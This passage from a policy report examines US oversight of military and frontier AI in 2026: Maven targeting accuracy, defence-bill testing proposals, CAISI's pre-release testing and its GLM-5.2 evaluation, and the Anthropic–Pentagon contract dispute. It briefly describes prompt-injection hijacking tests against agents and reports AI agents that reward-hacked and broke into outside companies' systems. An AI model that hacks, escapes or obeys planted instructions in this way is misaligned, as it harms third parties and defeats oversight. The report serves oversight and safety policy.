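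But those checks take time. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds, although many officers could share the work. Kane and Chaudhry also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10 percent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

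Kane and Chaudhry accept that the evidence so far does not point to a specific AI error in the strike on the Iranian school, so the strike does not clearly support their case. They put the death toll at 156 rather than 175.

They are more convincing when they say there is no public record of how accurate the system was. They also claim that nobody inside the programme knows, but outsiders cannot really establish that, since the figures could be classified. If the Pentagon has not checked, it could do so fairly easily by having analysts compare a random sample of 300 of Maven's identifications with what was really there. If the true accuracy were still about 60 percent, the estimate would be within about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the 24-point gap with human analysts had closed.

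Accuracy has to be much higher in a large campaign than in a small one. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would put about 13 of 13,000 strikes on the wrong target.

### Proposals in the fiscal 2027 bill

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed several changes to AI testing, and the full committee approved its defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The subcommittee's draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have created a central programme for reporting AI incidents. It defined incidents to include near misses and any system that operates outside its approved limits, even if it does no harm. It also would have protected people who report in good faith from retaliation.

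Under this draft, an official would sort incidents by whether they need a response locally, from one programme or across the department. For the last group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm that the fix was in place before anyone could continue using the system. A rule like this might have helped at Dhahran, where the Army already knew about the clock error, but it would help less with errors that nobody notices.

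The same draft would write the 30-day target for new models into law as an objective for platforms that serve many parts of the Pentagon. The AI office would have to set up security tests and a register of each model's versions and performance, and comply with all applicable test rules. Few such rules may apply to chatbots, because the AI manual excludes generative models. The office would also have to report to Congress each year on its progress towards the 30-day objective, but not on how often the models failed.

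Another section would give the Pentagon a year to write new rules on testing, human intervention and record-keeping. The rules would cover autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets, including software like Maven.

The final text that the U.S. House of Representatives released in December includes at least one of the subcommittee's proposals, for regional test hubs. It also has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on an alternative testing route for some programmes. Senators from both parties have proposed a separate bill on models already in use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

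None of the subcommittee's proposals would specify how much of a test to repeat when a model changes. The draft directs the Pentagon to write criteria for quickly fielding systems after "material changes" to their software, models or data, but does not define "material", just as Directive 3000.09 does not define "substantially". If every new version counts as a material change, testers will have to run thousands of new trials several times a year.

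## Government testing of commercial models before release

The Pentagon buys its general-purpose models from a handful of companies, so government testers could examine each new version once, before release, instead of each agency testing it separately. Two programmes do some of this work. CAISI, the model-testing centre in the Commerce Department, has had agreements with developers since 2024. Executive Order 14409 created the second programme in June 2026, and the NSA director decides which models are powerful enough for early review under it. Developers take part voluntarily in both. The tests mainly measure how much a model could help someone do harm, especially by hacking. Results on such tests don't indicate whether a model follows its operators' instructions.

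### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported an agreement with Musk's company xAI the following March. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its older ones to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the "super intelligence" label as part of an effort to change how people talk about AI.

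The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a public version refused to write attack code, testers would not learn whether it could. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

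By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. That total includes tests done after release, and NIST did not list the models or the findings, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested before release or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to it.

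CAISI gets help from other agencies through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members in November 2024 included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and assess risks together. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The arrangement makes sense because CAISI has only about 30 staff, and a test of nuclear knowledge needs people who know which answers are dangerous.

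### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows in detail how the center tests models. It compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with American models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and also examines its security and safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights and run it.

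CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it had set up the model correctly. It accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of these models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off but with the refusals their developers had trained into them still in place.

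One hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for reaching each of up to 16 stages. Another, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system. The software tests included SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of repairs to real programs, and PortBench, a private CAISI test that involves rewriting a program in another language. These were the percentage scores:

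| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

CAISI reported standard errors of about 3 points for each of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive. If the two scores are independent, the 9-point gap between them has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

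GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points below it on CAISI's private one. The two tests measure different skills, which may explain part of the wider gap, but the public questions may also have been in GLM-5.2's training data. Z.ai had claimed that the model was about as good at coding as much stronger American models, and the private test gave CAISI good reason to doubt that.

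To compare models over time, CAISI combined the benchmarks into a single scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 91 percent. GLM-5.2 scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

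GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 longer tasks that involved building an attack without an obvious criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

The part of the evaluation closest to controllability tested whether an outsider could take over an AI agent. CAISI gave the model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in them telling the agent to do something harmful. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. An intelligence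 agency would want to know this before letting an agent read an adversary's emails. However, the test covers only disobedience that an attacker causes, so it would not cover a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody had hijacked the agents.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to set up a process for reviewing advanced models before release (Section 3; Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work, and the Commerce Department is consulted only through NIST's director.

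Before officials can designate a model a "covered frontier model" under the order, they must have a classified set of benchmarks for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding flaws in software, and a threshold score. A model that scores above the threshold qualifies. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA, and other officials in the Pentagon. Because the threshold is secret, a company may not know whether its model qualifies, so the order lets it ask the government during development.

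If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that a bank or an electricity company, for example, can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order sets no minimum period of access for the government.

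The order does not describe what happens if the tests go badly. It sets no pass mark for release and no duty to fix problems, and section 3 gives officials no power to delay a launch. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. This limits how officials can read section 3 but does not remove their powers under other laws.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed 90 days of access. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the president cancelled a signing ceremony in May after pressure from technology figures including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, saying he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the draft had ruled out licensing.

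The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about these models would attract attackers.

### The publication halt and the withheld framework

The White House began restricting CAISI before the president signed the order. *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report by Gold, describes how the centre deleted its announcement of the May agreements within days, at the White House's request, because the announcement would conflict with the coming order. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. If that included meetings of TRAINS, the taskforce CAISI was supposed to chair,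 CAISI could not attend them.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST (2026) still released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, which also includes scores for several American models.

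The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework for developers on time. It did not publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

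Parts of the government's private AI rulebook have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models stay in highly secure environments with detailed records of who uses them, and "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff, would have limited access. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though CAISI can download those once they are public.

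On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This makes some sense, since the NSA cannot tell whether a model exceeds the threshold without testing it. But testing more models will leave less time for each.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version seems to have appeared since. It is also unclear how the framework relates to the accord with six developers, which Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is meant to carry out.

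CAISI has meanwhile returned to publishing methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. On 24 November, CAISI published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which generally means how much a model improves what a person can do. The guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Neither publication reports test results for an unreleased American model.

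The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to an Associated Press report carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) on 8 November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has always been part of the executive branch, so it was never strictly independent of the president. But an informal reporting line makes it harder for outsiders to know who influenced a finding, especially a secret one.

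### Cyber skill and obedience

The order's benchmark measures what a model can do in cyber operations, and nothing in the order's published text covers whether the model follows its operators' instructions. A model that is excellent at hacking and stops when told to would exceed the NSA's threshold, while one that is poor at hacking but hides its mistakes from its users would not. An Army unit planning fuel deliveries has more reason to worry about the second model. A military cyber unit might treat a high score as a reason to buy a model.

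A model that pursues the wrong objective can do more damage if it is skilled at hacking, so the threshold could be a sensible way to decide which models most need a test for misalignment. The order does not require such a test. In theory, officials could interpret the framework's undefined term "national security risk" broadly enough to cover loss of control, but that would not help much unless they also had benchmarks for it.

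CAISI's remit is broader than the order's, but it also emphasises misuse. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, commits it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other tests. CAISI's tasks also include looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A test for covert behaviour in a Chinese model could presumably work on an American one, but the page lists no equivalent task for American models.

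CAISI's blog has a post on models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents, which is close to the reward hacking behind the Hugging Face attack. Its senior staff have included Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI therefore seems to have had the expertise to test for misalignment. But it appears not to have published an evaluation of whether an American model pursues objectives its developer did not intend, and the GLM-5.2 assessment contains no such test either. CAISI may have done this work privately, since most of its evaluations are unpublished.

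The omission reflects a wider policy shift. According to the Congressional Research Service, the focus has moved since the Biden administration from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security, which includes protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. Because misalignment can occur without an attacker, a security review can easily miss it.

The review also comes too late for some of these failures. If companies submit versions that are nearly ready for launch, they may have been using a model internally for months before the government first sees it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were partly running on an unreleased model, so a government test shortly before launch would not have prevented that attack.

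An agency trying to meet NSPM-11's requirements therefore gets limited help from either programme. The agency could reuse CAISI's tests of hacking skill or resistance to hijacking, but would still need its own evidence that a model is steerable and controllable in the job it will do.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could tune a model to published questions, as may have happened with GLM-5.2, or train it to fail them to avoid review. Some questions may contain working attacks or classified knowledge, and publishing an exact threshold would show adversaries which skills worry the NSA.

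These reasons are much weaker for the framework. Companies need to know which models it covers, how the government protects their trade secrets and how to become a trusted partner. Publishing that information would not reveal any test questions. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models, so a company could lose business because of rules it had not seen. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

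CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that a tester can keep its questions private and still publish useful results. The centre did not release its hijacking test or PortBench, but it explained how each worked and gave scores with margins of error. The NSA could publish similar reports on models already on the market, perhaps leaving out the most sensitive results.

The NSA director's broad authority makes outside checks more important. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for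 money. But they do depend on the Pentagon, so it would be harder for them to contradict the NSA than to resist a developer.

The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. This seems the easier reform, because it would reveal nothing about the tests and would let a rejected hospital or utility find out what it lacked.

Others would move the work out of the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that a civilian agency would be easier to scrutinise. Gold reports that much of the industry prefers CAISI, while some in the administration favour the NSA. The NSA has more experience of offensive hacking, but its rules on sensitive information could make it hard to share findings with the developer, who has to fix the model. Moving the work to a civilian agency would not guarantee openness, since the White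 House told CAISI, which is civilian, to stop publishing.

### Voluntary access or a licence

Voluntary testing has practical advantages. A company that cooperates may provide a version of its model without safeguards, explain how it works and help interpret odd results, while a company compelled to take part might hand over only what the law requires. Officials can also change a voluntary programme quickly when models change. Defenders of the administration told CNN that a formal regulatory system could soon be out of date.

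The main weakness is that companies can decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. So far the largest American developers have mostly cooperated. Google, for example, gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July. But what happened to Anthropic in June may be part of the reason these developers cooperated.

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns that users could get around their safeguards. The controls effectively took both models off the market until the company strengthened their security. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to partners the government had approved. Both companies objected, and the models were later released widely. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary programme has reason to consider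 that the government can stop a release by other means.

Critics have attacked the arrangement as both too weak and too restrictive. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order does almost nothing to protect Americans because it is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the programme a "de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms have some merit, since the order places no duty on anyone, but officials have already shown that they can block a model without publishing the standard it failed.

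A formal licence would at least give companies a written standard and perhaps a right of appeal. It would also make every release depend on the government's speed, and CAISI is small. If the five developers with agreements each released a model every three months, CAISI would have 20 models to review each year. At 30 days each, it would usually have one or two reviews in progress, in addition to its work on Chinese models and standards. A delayed review could hold up a product, and the staff would be under pressure to approve it.

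Congress could instead require developers to submit their most capable models for testing without requiring approval before release. This would cover companies that refuse to take part voluntarily, and a slow review would not block a launch. However, the government would gain no new power to stop a model that failed, and would have to rely on export controls and any other powers it already has. Officials have published little about their tests, so requiring access is easier to justify than requiring models to pass. According to the Congressional Research Service, one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

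### Proposals for a larger CAISI

Any of these options would need more testers. CAISI has less than $15 million a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many staff. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall was newly appointed to the post in May, but Gold later reported that Representative Ro Khanna had written to the commerce secretary about the lack of a permanent director.

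The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, roughly four to ten times CAISI's present budget. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and special hiring rules to help it compete with AI companies for recruits.

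Unlike the order, the proposal explicitly covers a model's own behaviour. CAISI+ would test for "deception or power-seeking" as well as for help with weapons, and would fund research on alignment and control. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could send urgent warnings to the National Security Council. If the centre shared its results, agencies buying a model could check them for evidence of misalignment.

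Much of the setup money would pay for a secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require the model's weights, which a developer is unlikely to share if a foreign spy could steal them. The facility could be fairly small. The federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's training clusters. At present, CAISI can have fuller access to Chinese models than to American ones. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, it had the Chinese model's weights but used the American models through cloud services.

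The incidents of summer 2026 added another reason for such a facility. Government testers also run hacking exercises on models with reduced safeguards, so they face the same risk as the companies that an agent will escape. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems after a testing contractor made a configuration mistake. An isolated facility would make such accidents less likely, although OpenAI had believed that its agents were isolated.

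The federation wanted CAISI+ fully running by early 2027, which no longer looks achievable. It recommends that Congress authorise the centre for five years, with an independent review after three and annual reports on its performance. That would make it harder for the White House to shut the centre down quietly, but would not by itself stop officials from withholding test results. The federation is more cautious about legal powers, asking the White House to study whether the centre needs authority to demand access to models or subpoena records after an incident. Until Congress acted on that study, a developer could still refuse to submit a model.

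## Contracts, and who may change or switch off a military AI system

Government testing of AI models is voluntary, but a developer needs a contract to sell its model to the Pentagon, so the contract can set terms that the voluntary programmes leave out. The terms that caused the most trouble in 2026 were about two kinds of control. One is the operators' ability to notice that a system is going wrong and correct it, which NSPM-11 calls controllability. The other is the government's assurance that no supplier can withhold, weaken or change the system.

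If an Army unit runs a model on its own computers, no company can cut off its access, but its staff may not know how to repair a fault. If the unit reaches the model through the developer's data centre, engineers there might repair the fault within hours, but they could also end the service in minutes.

### Both kinds of control in NSPM-11

Section 2(c) of the White House directive requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be controllable, and that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval would also permit disabling a system. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), suggests that it would, because it applies "without prior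 approval" to disabling and degrading as well as modifying.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's guide for suppliers, reads this as a duty to use contract clauses. But a company could still shut a system down in breach of such a clause, and the government could then seek compensation. The memorandum also allows "other means", and the surest is for the agency to run its own copy of the model on computers that the supplier can't reach.

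Under section 3(b), agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. A company could in principle lose its contract for delivering models that nobody can steer, since section 2 covers that too. But "conduct" fits a supplier's refusal or interference better than a model's misbehaviour, and President Trump signed the memorandum three months after the Pentagon had broken with a supplier over a refusal.

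### Any lawful use, with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

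That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a general policy when his AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the limits on a model come from the law and the Pentagon's own rules, and the supplier adds none.

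Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance partly because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and partly because Claude might not be reliable and could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei said the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

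The best argument for Anthropic's position on weapons is that a use can be lawful and still be beyond a model's ability. Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that choose their own targets, so an "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon build Claude into one. Whether Claude can tell a tank from a tractor is an empirical question, and Anthropic probably had more evidence on it than anyone else, partly because the Pentagon's AI test manual leaves out generative models.

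The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and military officers are accountable for how the country fights, while a company's executives are not. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the research chief who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations. If Michael's account is right, though, a commander facing a drone attack might have had to wait for the company to respond.

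The America First Policy Institute supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

A contract might have reconciled the two positions on weapons. It could require the developer to disclose which tasks its model has failed at or has not been tested on, and require a named official to sign before anyone uses the model for them. The Pentagon would still make the decision, and the warning would be on record. This would not have settled the argument over surveillance, where Anthropic objected to the use itself as well as to the risk of error.

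### The supply-chain label and OpenAI's deal

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred anyone who does business with the armed forces from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth's ban had no statutory basis. Hegseth signed the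 formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked this use to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

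OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a message to staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he was judging a rival's deal. If the layer was software that screens requests, it might have been a stronger limit than Anthropic's contract terms, because a filter can block a request, while contract terms rely on the customer to obey them. But a filter that OpenAI controls could now conflict with NSPM-11's rule against suppliers preventing use.

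In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies, but not Anthropic, to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", Vincent reported.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10, US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
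|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court took the risk to be | Sabotage or other covert subversion | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

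In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law the government used was aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had bargained in the open. She also described how the technology works, based on evidence the government did not rebut. Once Claude is running on a national security network, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

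The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, and in April it declined to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military technology during a war. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't rely on old versions that "remain trapped in amber".

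The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI restrictions for years while the Pentagon kept doing business with it (opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

The two courts described different stages of a model's use, and both descriptions seem accurate. Anthropic has no control over the version already in use but a great deal over the next version. A supplier could therefore interfere most easily when the Pentagon changes versions, which it aims to do within 30 days of each release under the strategy. Good testing of each new version could catch some interference, though a well-hidden change might pass.

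The majority's reasoning applies to every developer, since all of them shape their models in training. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. Excluding Anthropic removed a supplier that had openly refused certain uses, but the technical risk remained. The Pentagon took the open refusal as a sign that the company might later interfere secretly. Lin saw no basis for that inference, and a company planning sabotage would have little reason to announce its objections first.

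Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, would have limited the 2018 law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. This could also affect reliability, because a supplier that fears the label may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model is not ready for a task.

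On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Unless the court has acted since, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude in December under the 2018 law, even though a judge has struck down the other designation.

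### When the developer has the fix

Suppose an Army headquarters uses a commercial model on a classified network to merge reports of enemy vehicles. The developer, testing its public version, discovers that the model sometimes treats an old sighting as a new one, so commanders could fire at a place the enemy has left. It trains a corrected version. Several people could now do something, at speeds that can only be rough guesses:

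| Who | What they may do | Plausible speed | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Stop using the model or check its work by hand | Minutes | They have to know about the fault |
| Developer | Warn the Pentagon and deliver the corrected version | Hours to days | It can't reach the copy in service or see how staff use it |
| Pentagon testers and the official who approves the change | Test the new version and put it into service | Days to weeks | NSPM-11 sets no deadline and names no approving official |
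| NSA director | Issue an emergency directive | Hours | The fault may not count as an information security threat |

If the headquarters handles 400 reports a day and the fault affects 1 in 200, the model will put two vehicles in the wrong place each day. If approving a repair takes 30 days, that adds up to 60 errors, compared with 6 if it takes three days. But if the developer warns the staff at once, and they catch nine errors in ten by checking the times on the reports, only 6 will get through during the 30-day wait. Nobody needs approval to issue a warning or check a report, so warning the staff quickly may matter more than speeding up the repair.

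The ban on unapproved changes protects the headquarters from a faulty fix. If retraining introduced a new fault affecting 1 report in 20, the corrected version would make 60 errors in three days, as many as the old version makes in a month. The ban also protects against an enemy who breaks into the developer's systems, because an automatic update could carry malicious changes to every headquarters at once. And it prevents a company from using an update to get its way in a dispute with the government.

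The bar does the most harm when the danger is urgent and the people in charge don't recognise it. OpenAI and Anthropic could halt their own work when their models misbehaved in the summer. A developer equally worried about a model on a military network could only send a warning and hope that the right officer acted on it. It might also struggle to improve its fix, because the reports that the model got wrong would be classified.

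Government control does not guarantee quick fixes either. In 1991 the Army completely controlled the Patriot's software, and the corrected version still took ten days to reach Dhahran.

The rule could also conflict with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. A company could obey such an order for a military system only if it had kept the ability to shut the system down, which NSPM-11 is meant to remove. There would be no conflict if the order went instead to the agency running the model.

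A contract could reduce the delay by providing for approval in advance, which the memorandum does not appear to rule out. The developer could deliver an urgent correction to a separate copy of the system on the same network, and testers would run both versions on the same reports. An officer on duty could then switch to the new version, and switch back if it did worse. The contract would have to define which changes are "material", since NSPM-11 does not.

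### Several suppliers, termination and waivers

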